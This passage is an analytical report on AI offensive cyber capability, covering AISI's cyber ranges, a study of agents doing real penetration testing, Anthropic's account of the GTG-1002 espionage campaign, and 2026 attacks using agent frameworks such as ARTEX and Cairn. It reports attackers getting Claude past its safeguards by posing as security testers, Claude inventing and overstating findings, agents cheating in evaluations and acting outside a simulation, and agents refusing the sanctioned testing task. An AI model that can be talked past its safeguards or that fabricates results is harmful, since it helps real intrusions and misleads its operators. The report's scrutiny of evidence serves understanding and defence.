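The missing penalty for setting off alarms could matter a great deal. If each step had a 5% chance of setting off an alarm that ended the attack, only about 19% of otherwise successful 32-step runs would finish. The 5% is an invented figure, and the calculation again assumes independence between steps. An agent that needs five tries per step would presumably set off more alarms than one that succeeds on the first try.

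A completed run is also weaker evidence if the agent took a shortcut. In July AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In a separate exercise with seven models and 122 runs, some agents acted outside the simulation.

### Zero Energy

Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research and adds some of the missing defences. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the range's protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators, and endpoint protection (software on each machine that looks for malicious activity). The security firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design.

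Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted route to the target, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The agent started on a Kali Linux machine and had no password for the company's network. AISI's only instruction was to obtain a scrambled copy of the chief administrator's password for the research department.

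| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that one further GPT-6 Astra run stopped early because of an infrastructure fault. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, but this was its fastest run, and a typical one took nearly three times as long.

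AISI had spent five months on the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The models also worked in a way that was new to AISI. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools.

A misconfigured router in the range made the task easier than AISI had intended, because the models could reach protected internal servers without first breaking into the outside machines. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed, so the error doesn't explain the difference between the models. But because of the error, the test provides little evidence about whether models can break in from outside. AISI plans to start some future runs outside the network and others inside it.

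AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it didn't work well in the simulation. This matters because the goal of the test was to obtain a stored password. The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, and the network had no real users or cloud services. However, the NCSC thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI considers the results a lower bound, because a better scaffold, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve them.

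Twelve successes in a row are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is reliable on this network. A system that succeeded only 80% of the time would have about a 7% chance of doing this. The runs are much weaker evidence about other networks, because all twelve used the same layout with the same mistakes in it. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI testing firm Irregular, reports lower success rates on the firm's own set of end-to-end attack scenarios. The average rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

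Zero Energy had automatic protection but no person or AI to respond to an alarm. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Irregular tests evasion in separate short tasks, so a good score doesn't show that a model could stay hidden through a whole intrusion.

Haigh also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He expects downloadable models to be as capable during 2027. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, he added that such attacks would be detectable, which helps only if defenders react in time. The median run took 15 hours, so a team would have a good chance to intervene if it read its alarms promptly, but might be too late if it left them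 until the next morning.

### The cyber time horizon

AISI has only a few ranges, so it measures the rate of progress with a larger set of short, self-contained tasks, such as attacking one website or taking apart one program. It rates each task by the time a human expert would need. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task at which it would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, this was 16 minutes.

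In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8 times a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, which means growth of nearly 6 times a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but leaves open whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

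The test had become too easy to measure the longest tasks these models can complete. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and the sixth too once AISI removed the token limit. When a model rarely fails, the test can put only a lower bound on its time horizon.

AISI set that limit at 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of what it allows on the ranges, to keep results comparable over time. The limit leads the results to understate what the models can do. The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. But the 4.7-month figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out.

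Other groups have found similar rates. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures how long a software task AI models can complete, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals for comparison, put the doubling time for offensive cyber tasks at 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. These figures support the claim of rapid growth on self-contained tasks, but they don't show that success against defended networks is growing at the same rate.

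### ARTEMIS on a live network

Simulations largely leave out the forgotten machines, odd devices and other people's work found on real networks. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professional testers and several AI agents look for flaws in a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines.

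Everyone had an ordinary student account. Each professional received $2,000 and was asked to work for at least ten hours. A researcher watched the agents throughout and could stop them, and the university's IT staff checked for signs of trouble.

The researchers built their own scaffold, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model divides the work among other agents, with at most eight running at once in this study. A separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. ARTEMIS also summarises its progress and starts afresh from the summary, which let it work for 16 hours, though the study counted only the first ten hours. Of the other agents, Codex stopped within 20 minutes and CyAgent within two hours.

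Each finding earned points for technical difficulty and for severity, from 1 for a minor observation to 8 for a critical flaw. A tester who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it got a lower difficulty score.

| Participant | Findings submitted | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-best human | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
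| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, though its rank depends a little on the scoring. Its nine valid findings would have put it third on a simple count, behind two people with 13 each, and it was also third on difficulty alone. The winner had a head start, having studied the network from outside before receiving a test machine. Second or third out of eleven is still a strong result for models from 2025.

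The agents were less accurate than the professionals. Two of the better version's 11 reports were false, as were five of the GPT-5 version's, while eight of the ten professionals submitted no false reports. ARTEMIS also struggled with programs that must be operated through a graphical interface.

On a network of thousands of machines, GPT-5 scored 53.2 with the ARTEMIS scaffold, 38.6 with Codex and 19.4 with CyAgent. The scaffold mattered much less on Cybench, a set of short capture-the-flag exercises, where GPT-5 scored 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent. Unlike those exercises, the network test required the agent to keep track of its work for hours. Capture-the-flag scores can therefore miss much of what determines whether a long attack succeeds. Two other agents, Claude Code and MAPTA, scored zero because they refused the task, so their scores don't measure their skill.

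Lin and colleagues put the cost of certain versions of ARTEMIS at $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional tester. That may not be what it cost to achieve second place, and someone also has to spend time weeding out the false reports.

The study comes closer to real conditions than any of the ranges, but it scored participants on separate vulnerabilities and did not require anyone to carry an attack through to data theft. The IT staff also knew the testers were there, so even the best score is no evidence that an agent could have done the same work unnoticed.

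## How much of the 2025 espionage campaign did the AI carry out?

Anthropic's Claude probably did most of the technical work in an espionage campaign that the company detected in September 2025, but people built the attack system, chose the targets and approved the main steps. Almost everything public about the campaign comes from Anthropic, including the estimate that the AI did 80–90% of the work. The targets were real organisations that had not agreed to a test, so no neutral observer recorded the attacks in the way that researchers recorded ARTEMIS's work.

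### The campaign

The attackers, whom Anthropic calls GTG-1002, tried to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. It noticed the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, then spent ten days banning accounts, notifying affected organisations and working with the authorities.

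The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to split each attack into technical tasks, which other copies of Claude carried out. The attackers' own software connected these copies to scanners, password crackers and similar tools, kept track of progress and started each new stage. Nearly all of the tools were open source. The attackers got Claude to cooperate by posing as legitimate security testers.

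Anthropic has high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Logan Graham, who leads its Frontier Red Team, gave some of the reasons in sworn testimony to Congress in December 2025, published in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). He said the attackers hid behind a sophisticated network that pointed to China, chose targets that matched those of earlier Chinese operations, and kept Chinese working hours, including lunch breaks and national holidays. Working hours alone are weak evidence, since anyone can imitate them. Anthropic has kept some of the other evidence private, so outsiders can't fully check the attribution.

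### The six phases

Anthropic divided the campaign into six phases:

| Phase | What the AI did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing targets | Very little | Which organisations to attack |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets in parallel and looked for weak points | Whether to continue, after reviewing the results |
| 3. Finding and exploiting flaws | Wrote and tested exploits, then broke in | Whether to start active exploitation |
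| 4. Passwords and lateral movement | Collected passwords and certificates, and worked out what each one opened | Whether to use them, especially on sensitive systems |
| 5. Collecting data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Which data to take and keep |
| 6. Documentation | Recorded the stolen passwords, the data and the course of the attack | What to do next |

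After the sixth phase, the operators probably passed their access to other teams for longer-term spying.

In Anthropic's more detailed example of the third phase, Claude scanned a target and found a flaw that let an outsider make a server send requests on their behalf. It then wrote an exploit and used callbacks to confirm that it worked. After a person read its report and approved the attack, Claude broke in and began to map the internal network.

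In this example, the person approved the break-in rather late. A callback comes from the attacked machine, so Claude's test had already made the target do something its owner did not intend. The person apparently did not approve each test that led up to the break-in.

In a similar example from the fifth phase, Claude logged in to a database with stolen credentials, copied account details, created a hidden account for later access and downloaded the results. A person reviewed its findings and approved what to take only after these steps.

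### Where does the 80–90% come from?

Anthropic has defined the figure in at least three ways. Its report gave it as the AI's share of tactical work, with people supplying the other 10–20% of "total effort". Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that it was the share of the work that had previously required humans. His written statement gave it as the share of the campaign's tasks. These measures can give different results. Sorting a thousand stolen documents might count as one task out of twenty, but it could be most of the work if a person had to do it.

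Anthropic did not publish its calculation, but cited the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the pattern of activity. Its first public summary put the peak at thousands of requests per second, which it corrected the next day to thousands of requests in total, "often multiple per second". Even the lower rate is too fast for someone typing each request, but an ordinary script can send several requests per second, so the speed doesn't show that the AI was choosing the steps. Anthropic also observed that Claude took in far more data than it wrote out. This is more useful evidence because it suggests that Claude was analysing stolen files and not just explaining things to an operator.

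The examples allow a rough check. In the exploitation example, Claude worked for 1–4 hours and the person for 2–10 minutes, so the human share of the time could be anywhere from about 1% (2 minutes out of 242) to about 14% (10 out of 70). The database example took 2–6 hours of Claude's time and 5–20 minutes of a person's, which gives nearly the same range. If longer jobs had longer reviews, the human share in both examples was about 3–5%.

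That is lower than Anthropic's estimate of 10–20%, so that estimate must either include human work that the examples leave out or measure something other than time. The examples do leave out the work of building the attack system. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this the hardest part of the operation and said it took a great deal of human work, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*.

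The more often the attackers reuse the system, the less human work its construction adds per target. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it took 600 hours to build. That is 20 hours for each of 30 targets, far more than the few minutes spent on approvals, but only two hours for each of 300. The first campaign is therefore a poor guide to how much human work later campaigns with the same system would need.

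A bigger problem is that Anthropic could see only what the attackers did with Claude. They may also have spent hours discussing targets, checking findings with other tools or repairing servers, and this work might not appear in Anthropic's records. The company's estimate of the human share is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

Graham also gave a preliminary estimate that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one human operator. That would make the AI's share about 91% of the labour, close to the headline figure of 80–90%, but both estimates presumably come from the same records. It seems reasonable to accept that the AI did most of the hands-on work, but the evidence doesn't support a figure that precise.

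### Who made the decisions?

The share of the time or actions that an AI accounts for doesn't measure its share of the important decisions. Suppose someone attacks the print shop with an agent that sends 2,000 requests, while the person makes four decisions: to attack this shop, use the exploit, log in with the administrator's password and copy the customer database. The person took only 0.2% of the actions but could have stopped the attack at any of those four decisions. By the same count, a simple scanner that checks thousands of addresses after one command is more than 99% autonomous, although it makes no choices of its own.

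Anthropic estimated that human operators had to step in at perhaps four to six critical points in each hacking campaign. How much they contributed at those points depends on how often they rejected or changed Claude's plans, which Anthropic hasn't published. If they approved nearly everything after a two-minute read, they could probably have removed the approvals and accepted a few more failures, but if they often had to correct Claude, it would have achieved much less without them. CyberScoop reported that Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, also complained that outsiders didn't know how often people had intervened or how reliable the AI's results were.

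Claude made some choices that a simple scanner couldn't. It worked out which stolen passwords opened which systems, picked out databases worth searching and judged which of the stolen data were valuable. These choices shaped what the attackers obtained, even though people had picked the target and made the final decisions about the data.

The attackers' working hours, which Anthropic used to identify them, also suggest that the operation depended on people more than their few minutes of recorded work would imply. Klein told CyberScoop that the group mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off. An agent that rarely needed people could have kept working through the night. The operators may have preferred to watch it, or the system may have stopped at each approval until someone came back to the office.

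Descriptions of the campaign varied widely. In November, Republican leaders of the House Committee on Homeland Security called it "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous" in the headline of *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). At the December hearing, one of them, Josh Brecheen, said it showed that such attacks needed little or no human interaction. Graham testified at the same hearing that the attack "still fundamentally required a human operator", which fits the evidence better.

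### Invented findings

Anthropic reported that Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks because the operators had to check every claimed result carefully.

Some of these errors are much easier to catch than others. Software can test a password by trying to log in, although failed logins may alert defenders. Deciding whether a document is secret or already public usually requires someone who knows the subject, and a spy agency that gets this wrong may act on worthless information.

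Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the errors slowed the operators and limited the campaign's effectiveness, but he didn't estimate how much time the operators lost. A person probably couldn't have carefully checked hours of unreliable work in the 2–10 minutes given in Anthropic's first example. That example may have gone unusually smoothly, or the operators may have done much of their checking outside Claude, where Anthropic couldn't see it. If either is true, humans did a larger share of the work than the examples suggest.

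### The critics' case

The most basic objection is that the evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, which has an interest in the story. Anthropic sells the model, and it used its report to urge security teams to adopt AI for defence. It named no victims, so outsiders can't ask them what happened. But the report also embarrassed Anthropic by showing that attackers had got past its safeguards.

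Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, criticised the lack of indicators of compromise, according to CyberScoop. These indicators are technical traces, such as the addresses of attackers' servers, that let other organisations search their own records for the same intruder. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared them privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with the company. Graham later testified that other leading AI companies were among the recipients. This may help those organisations defend themselves, but the public can't use the indicators to check Anthropic's account.

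Beaumont also objected that the attackers used ordinary methods that defenders can already detect. This is a good reason to doubt that the campaign was technically advanced, and Graham agreed that it had produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. But it is weak evidence about autonomy, which depends on who operated the tools. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports that Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and NYU, called the attacks trivial but worried about how far the AI had coordinated them.

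Other academics also doubted the coordination. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, told Live Science that the campaign looked like a mix of human and AI work, and that existing automation could be similarly efficient. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many details plausible, including the invented findings and the low success rate, but thought the account was probably overstated.

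Mitrokotsa's objection is strongest for scanning and password testing, which attackers automated long before language models. It is weaker for writing an exploit for a particular flaw or judging the value of unfamiliar documents, which are harder to reduce to fixed steps. Anthropic published no breakdown of the work, so it is unknown how much of the 80–90% was scanning that a cheaper tool could have done.

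The low success rate is another reason for caution. If "a handful" means three to five, between 10% and 17% of the targets were breached. It is unclear whether that is poor or quite good for attacks on large companies and governments, because there is no comparable figure for human spies attacking the same organisations. Some accounts did not clearly separate attempts from successes. CyberScoop, for instance, began its article by reporting that Anthropic had claimed at least 30 breaches.

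Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, expected a Chinese state group to build its own system rather than use an American company's model, where it was likely to be caught, so she suggested that the attackers wanted attention. But they used many accounts and a concealed network, which is an odd way to seek publicity. Graham's simpler explanation is that they chose Claude because it was good at coding and at working as an agent.

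### Has anyone confirmed it?

The campaign now has an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attackers' observed methods. The entry seems to be based on Anthropic's account and is not independent confirmation of it. Its wording closely follows Anthropic's report, including the example of the server flaw and the list of tools, and it gives no victims' names or new technical evidence. MITRE is slightly more cautious than Anthropic about the attackers, whom it calls "likely" to be linked to China, but less careful about the results. It says Claude moved through networks and stole data at about 30 organisations, although most of the attempts failed.

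The catalogue also has no code for an AI that links the steps of an attack, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). MITRE can record that someone scanned a network or stole a password, but not whether a person or an AI chose that step. So even an entry based on separate evidence would not have shown how autonomous Claude was.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) that the victims included government and critical-infrastructure organisations in more than one country. The paper gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100, although the group had used only 30 of MITRE's techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers. It attributed the higher score to the group's use of an agent to connect those techniques. But the score is partly based on the AI's contribution,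 so it isn't separate evidence that the contribution was large. All three authors also work for Anthropic.

The sworn testimony makes deliberate invention less likely, since lying to Congress is a crime, but it doesn't make the estimates more accurate. No victim, and no investigator who examined a victim's machines, has given a public account. Such an account could show which intrusions succeeded and what the attackers took, but measuring the AI's share would also require the records of Claude's activity and some knowledge of what the operators did elsewhere.

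### The extortion case

Anthropic described an earlier case in its August 2025 threat report. According to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign*, an attacker used Claude in July to steal personal data on a large scale and extort the victims. Anthropic, however, says it identified the case in June.

In the extortion operation, the attacker entered victims' networks through compromised VPNs, which staff use to log in from outside, and people directed the work throughout. By contrast, GTG-1002's operators mostly reviewed results and approved the next stage. Anthropic called the shift a significant escalation, but it compared the two cases only in general terms, so the size of the change is unclear.

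By September 2026 Anthropic was calling GTG-1002 a "suspected" state-sponsored campaign, slightly more cautious wording than it had used before. Anthropic reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that the campaign's methods had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, and that people still set the targets.

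## What have criminals and states done with attack agents since then?

By November 2026, criminals and state-backed groups were using AI agents to break into real networks, mostly with stolen passwords or through flaws that already had patches. People still chose the targets in the best-documented cases, but they seem to have approved fewer steps than GTG-1002's operators did in 2025. Much of the evidence comes from security companies that found attackers' servers open to the internet. It is often good evidence of what the agents did, but not of what happened to the victims.

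### A zero-day in May

In March 2026 Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, still did not regard 2025 as a year in which AI had directly caused breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*. Two months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed attackers had developed with AI. Criminal groups had planned to use it in a mass attack on a popular open-source program for managing computers through a web page. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, but an attacker still needed a valid username and password.

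Google was highly confident that a model had helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. Its published evidence is mainly the script, which had textbook formatting, tutorial-style explanations and an invented severity score. This is good evidence that a model wrote the script, but a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the code. Google also argued that models are good at finding this kind of flaw. The developer had built in an exception that contradicted the program's own login rule. Such a mistake causes no crash for a fuzzer to detect, but a model or a person reading the code can notice the contradiction. Discovery by AI is therefore plausible but not proven.

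Google reported the flaw to the program's developer and thought this might have prevented the attack, so there may be no victims. The same report described a suspected Chinese group that used two agent frameworks, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agents chose their own reconnaissance tools and tested possible flaws, but Google did not report a break-in.

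### Credential theft in under six hours

Google's September report, *From Prompting to Autonomy*, describes a completed attack that Mandiant investigated in the second quarter of 2026. The attacker, who probably wanted money, broke into an organisation's cloud account and set up several agents there. The attacker used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of other parties' credentials in less than six hours, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026).

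The agents scanned for flaws, fixed problems as they arose and kept changing the addresses they attacked from, all without manual help. But ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* explains that they followed playbooks of instructions that the attacker had prepared in advance. The six hours may therefore leave out some of the human work. It is also unclear how many of the stolen credentials worked. On another attacker's server, Google found a dashboard for sorting and testing more than 23,800 stolen secrets, so some attackers had already automated that check.

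In September, Google still said it had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous systems against real targets. Anthropic's misuse report from the same month is consistent with this, as it found that people still set the targets. The malware catalogue Malpedia lists 37 numbered groups under that report, but only GTG-1002 under Anthropic's report on the 2025 campaign. The 37 groups do not represent 37 autonomous attacks, because misuse of AI includes much besides hacking.

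### What was on the exploit_agent server?

On 16 November, Google changed its assessment and reported that attackers had for the first time used language models to find and exploit flaws "without a human in the loop". The evidence came from a server that its operator had left open to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026).

The server held a program called exploit_agent, which was connected to several language models, including some that ran locally. The program compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, looks for the flaw that the patch fixed, writes an exploit and runs it. The server also held data stolen from victims and scripts for guessing passwords, exploring networks and installing webshells, which are hidden programs that let an intruder control a web server. One script removed webshells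 left by rival attackers.

Google had to infer who was involved. The victims' data suggested that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Comments in a configuration file were in Russian, which suggests that whoever wrote them knew the language but doesn't identify a group or a state.

The largest gap in the evidence is that Google did not establish that an exploit written by exploit_agent led to the data theft. It also did not say how many victims there were, as NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out. The operator could have stolen the data by guessing passwords with the other scripts. One comment in the file described exploit_agent as a "pilot", which suggests that the operator was still trying it out. Google's account is good evidence that someone built a system to attack without approval, but nothing public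 shows how often it succeeded. Google also used the finding to promote its own defence product in *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*.

### Why patched flaws are easier

A patch shows attackers where the flaw was. If an update adds the missing length check to the print shop's software, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find a mistake to exploit. To find a zero-day, they have to search the whole program without knowing whether it contains a flaw.

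Google gave much the same explanation, according to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*. For a patched flaw, a model can concentrate on just the two versions of the code, the release notes, and any published research or sample exploits. The patch also provides a test, because an exploit that works on the old version and fails on the new one has probably hit the right flaw. An agent can therefore practise on its own copies of the software without alerting anyone.

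People have long compared patches by hand, but the work is slow. Researchers had working AI-made exploits within a day of the disclosure of two flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers, according to OKDiario's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado*. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* reports that a campaign begun four days after the disclosure hit hundreds of organisations. That attacker probably used AI too, and in one case went from first entering a network to controlling its administrator account within minutes.

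### ARTEX

Many attackers didn't need to build a system like exploit_agent, because free ones were available. Security testers publish open-source frameworks for penetration testing, in which someone attacks a network with its owner's permission. The best known new framework, ARTEX, appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026.

ARTEX is a scaffold with no model of its own. The user connects it to outside models and sets the targets. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*, a model then divides the job into objectives, planner and worker agents carry them out with ordinary hacking tools, and a reporter agent describes the results and how to reproduce them. ARTEX keeps one record of the victim's systems and another of every goal, step and flaw, as *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* explains. After each update, the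 planner reads the record and chooses the next task. This helps ARTEX keep track of hours of work on a large network, which simpler agents in the ARTEMIS study struggled to do.

On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against governments, banks, hospitals, energy companies and others. In a public summary quoted in ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026), the bureau said that ARTEX lets people with little technical skill run complex attacks on several targets at once. @IT's *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX ログで分かる攻撃の特徴と痕跡* describes the alert's examples. Attackers stole the personal data of about 67,000 people from a South Korean financial institution. A breach involving ConnectWise Cloud Backup gave attackers potential access to more than 2,250 customers' systems.

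Microsoft named four groups linked to China and two linked to North Korea that had used ARTEX, but it found no new attack techniques. The developer removed the original from GitHub in October, but others had already made copies and a commercial version. In early November, more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels were open to the internet, according to the FBI, though some may belong to legitimate testers.

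According to Google, the cost of running good models is one of the main barriers for attackers, and some avoid it by stealing access. Mandiant investigated cases in which intruders ran up more than $100,000 a day in charges on a victim's cloud account. Amazon set up decoy servers that imitated AI services and received requests from attackers' ARTEX agents. In the most significant campaign it saw this way, the agents stole keys to AI services, and the attackers used those keys to cover the cost of searching for more.

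### Cairn's zero-day

The clearest record of an autonomous attack comes from another free framework, Cairn. Amazon found an attacker's copy running without a password, along with the operator's instructions and the AI's output. *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the operator gave the agents a list of addresses at East Asian universities outside mainland China and told them to get command-line access, and that the agents then chose their own methods.

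The agents tried for about 16 hours to get into one university's database server and failed. Elsewhere they collected about 80 real usernames from public pages and spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of names and passwords, which also failed. They then found that MONAI Label, an open-source program for medical imaging, did not properly restrict the names of uploaded files. About 11 minutes after they began to map the program's functions, they could write files anywhere on the server. They took full control of the server in a later session, so the title of IBTimes UK's *Root Access in 11 Minutes* is misleading.

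Amazon was highly confident that this was a zero-day, because it found no earlier patch, advisory or mention of the flaw. The program's maintainers published an advisory on 18 November and a corrected version on 22 November, according to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントが約11分で未知の脆弱性を発見・悪用、AWSが攻撃の実態を報告* (2026). They rated the flaw, CVE-2026-133968, critical. The evidence is much stronger than what Google published for its May case, because Amazon had a record of the agents' search and the maintainers confirmed the flaw. However, the target was fairly easy, because unrestricted file names are a well-known kind of mistake and the maintainers advise against running the program on untrusted networks.

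The operator did step in for one session, to connect the agents to a second university's network and direct them to target other machines there. Amazon linked the operator to China with moderate confidence, based on the language of the prompts, the time zone and the choice of targets.

Other companies have documented Cairn attacks. UA.News' *Amazon says AI agents found zero-day flaw in 11 minutes* reports that Palo Alto Networks counted 25 operations against at least 19 organisations and found that the agents had compromised at least 10 of them. In those cases the agents stole credentials and personal data, created lasting administrator accounts and altered a voting document on industry standards.

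### Five attacks in Switzerland

On 24 November 2026, Switzerland's Federal Office for Cybersecurity announced the country's first known attacks with AI agents. Inside IT's *Cyberangriffe mit KI* reported that every case the office knew of at that point had succeeded. Two days later, the office's director, Florian Schütz, put the total at five confirmed attacks, four of which had succeeded. Three had targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those had succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026).

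Success here means compromising a victim's computer systems. Schütz reported no major outages, so there is no sign that anyone lost power or water. CNA's *AI agents used in five cyber attacks in Switzerland, government says* lists electricity, water and telecommunications providers among the targets. That may be a misunderstanding, because Moneycab's *Erste Cyberangriffe auf kritische Schweizer Infrastruktur mit KI-Agenten* mentions electricity and drinking water only as examples of critical infrastructure. The office said the operators came from at least two sectors, without naming them.

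Four of the five attacks succeeded, but this doesn't mean that 80% of such attacks do, because companies reported attacks voluntarily and an organisation is more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt. The office has not named the attackers or the tools they used. Other governments made similar reports that week. Italy's computer security team had seen agents break into a large number of systems within a few hours, and Britain's NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

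### Which attack was the first?

Anthropic called the 2025 campaign the first reported espionage campaign that an AI had orchestrated. Google then claimed the first zero-day exploit developed with AI, and later the first fully automated discovery and exploitation of flaws. These claims don't contradict one another, because they concern different parts of an attack. The 2026 cases also differ in what people did:

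| Case | Who chose the targets? | Who did the technical work? | Who approved the attacks? | Who checked the results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-day exploit, May report | Criminal groups | AI and people, in unknown shares | Presumably the criminals | Unknown |
| Credential theft, September report | Unknown | Agents, after a person set them up | Apparently nobody during the run | Unknown |
| exploit_agent, November report | Probably the operator | The program, for finding and exploiting flaws | Nobody | Unknown |
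| Cairn attacks on universities | The operator | Agents | Apparently nobody | Agents tested whether they had access |

Otto (2026) makes a stronger claim on Google's behalf in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, writing that no person took part at any stage of the intrusion. The sentence he quotes from Google covers only finding and exploiting flaws, and leaves open who picked the French websites, ran the other scripts and took the data.

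Even the narrower claim may not hold, because the Cairn agents also found and exploited a flaw without approval, and they did it without a patch to guide them. Google dated exploit_agent's activity only to "the past quarter", so it isn't clear which came first. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, described an agent that looked for flaws, downloaded public exploits and tried them on targets. That agent counts only if an agent doesn't have to write its own exploit. Google's claim also covers only malicious attackers, which excludes the OpenAI agent that hacked the development platform Hugging Face that summer.

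Amazon, Google and Unit 42 all made these discoveries because someone, or in Unit 42's case the agent itself, had exposed a server. More careful attackers may have done the same things earlier without anyone noticing.

### Why did exploited zero-days rise?

Google counted an average of 8 exploited zero-days a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, with 22 in August 2026. Otto says the average of 11 covers the months before August. If it covers January to August, the other seven months averaged about 9.4, not much more than in 2025.

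August's total is unlikely to be pure chance. If zero-days appeared independently at an average of 11 a month, only about 0.2% of months would have 22 or more. But they don't appear independently. Attackers often chain several flaws, so one busy group can add several to a month's count.

Even a lasting rise in exploited zero-days would not show that AI caused it, because the count includes those found without a model's help. The count also depends on how many attacks defenders notice, and they may notice more as their tools improve. If models are most useful against patched flaws, as Google argues, their effect should appear mainly in attacks on those flaws, which a zero-day count leaves out.

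The overall numbers of disclosed and exploited flaws both nearly doubled between January and August, which is some sign that AI is helping attackers exploit more flaws. But defenders' AI tools were finding many more flaws in that period, and every patch they prompted gave attackers another flaw to study, so exploits could have increased even if attackers had used no AI.

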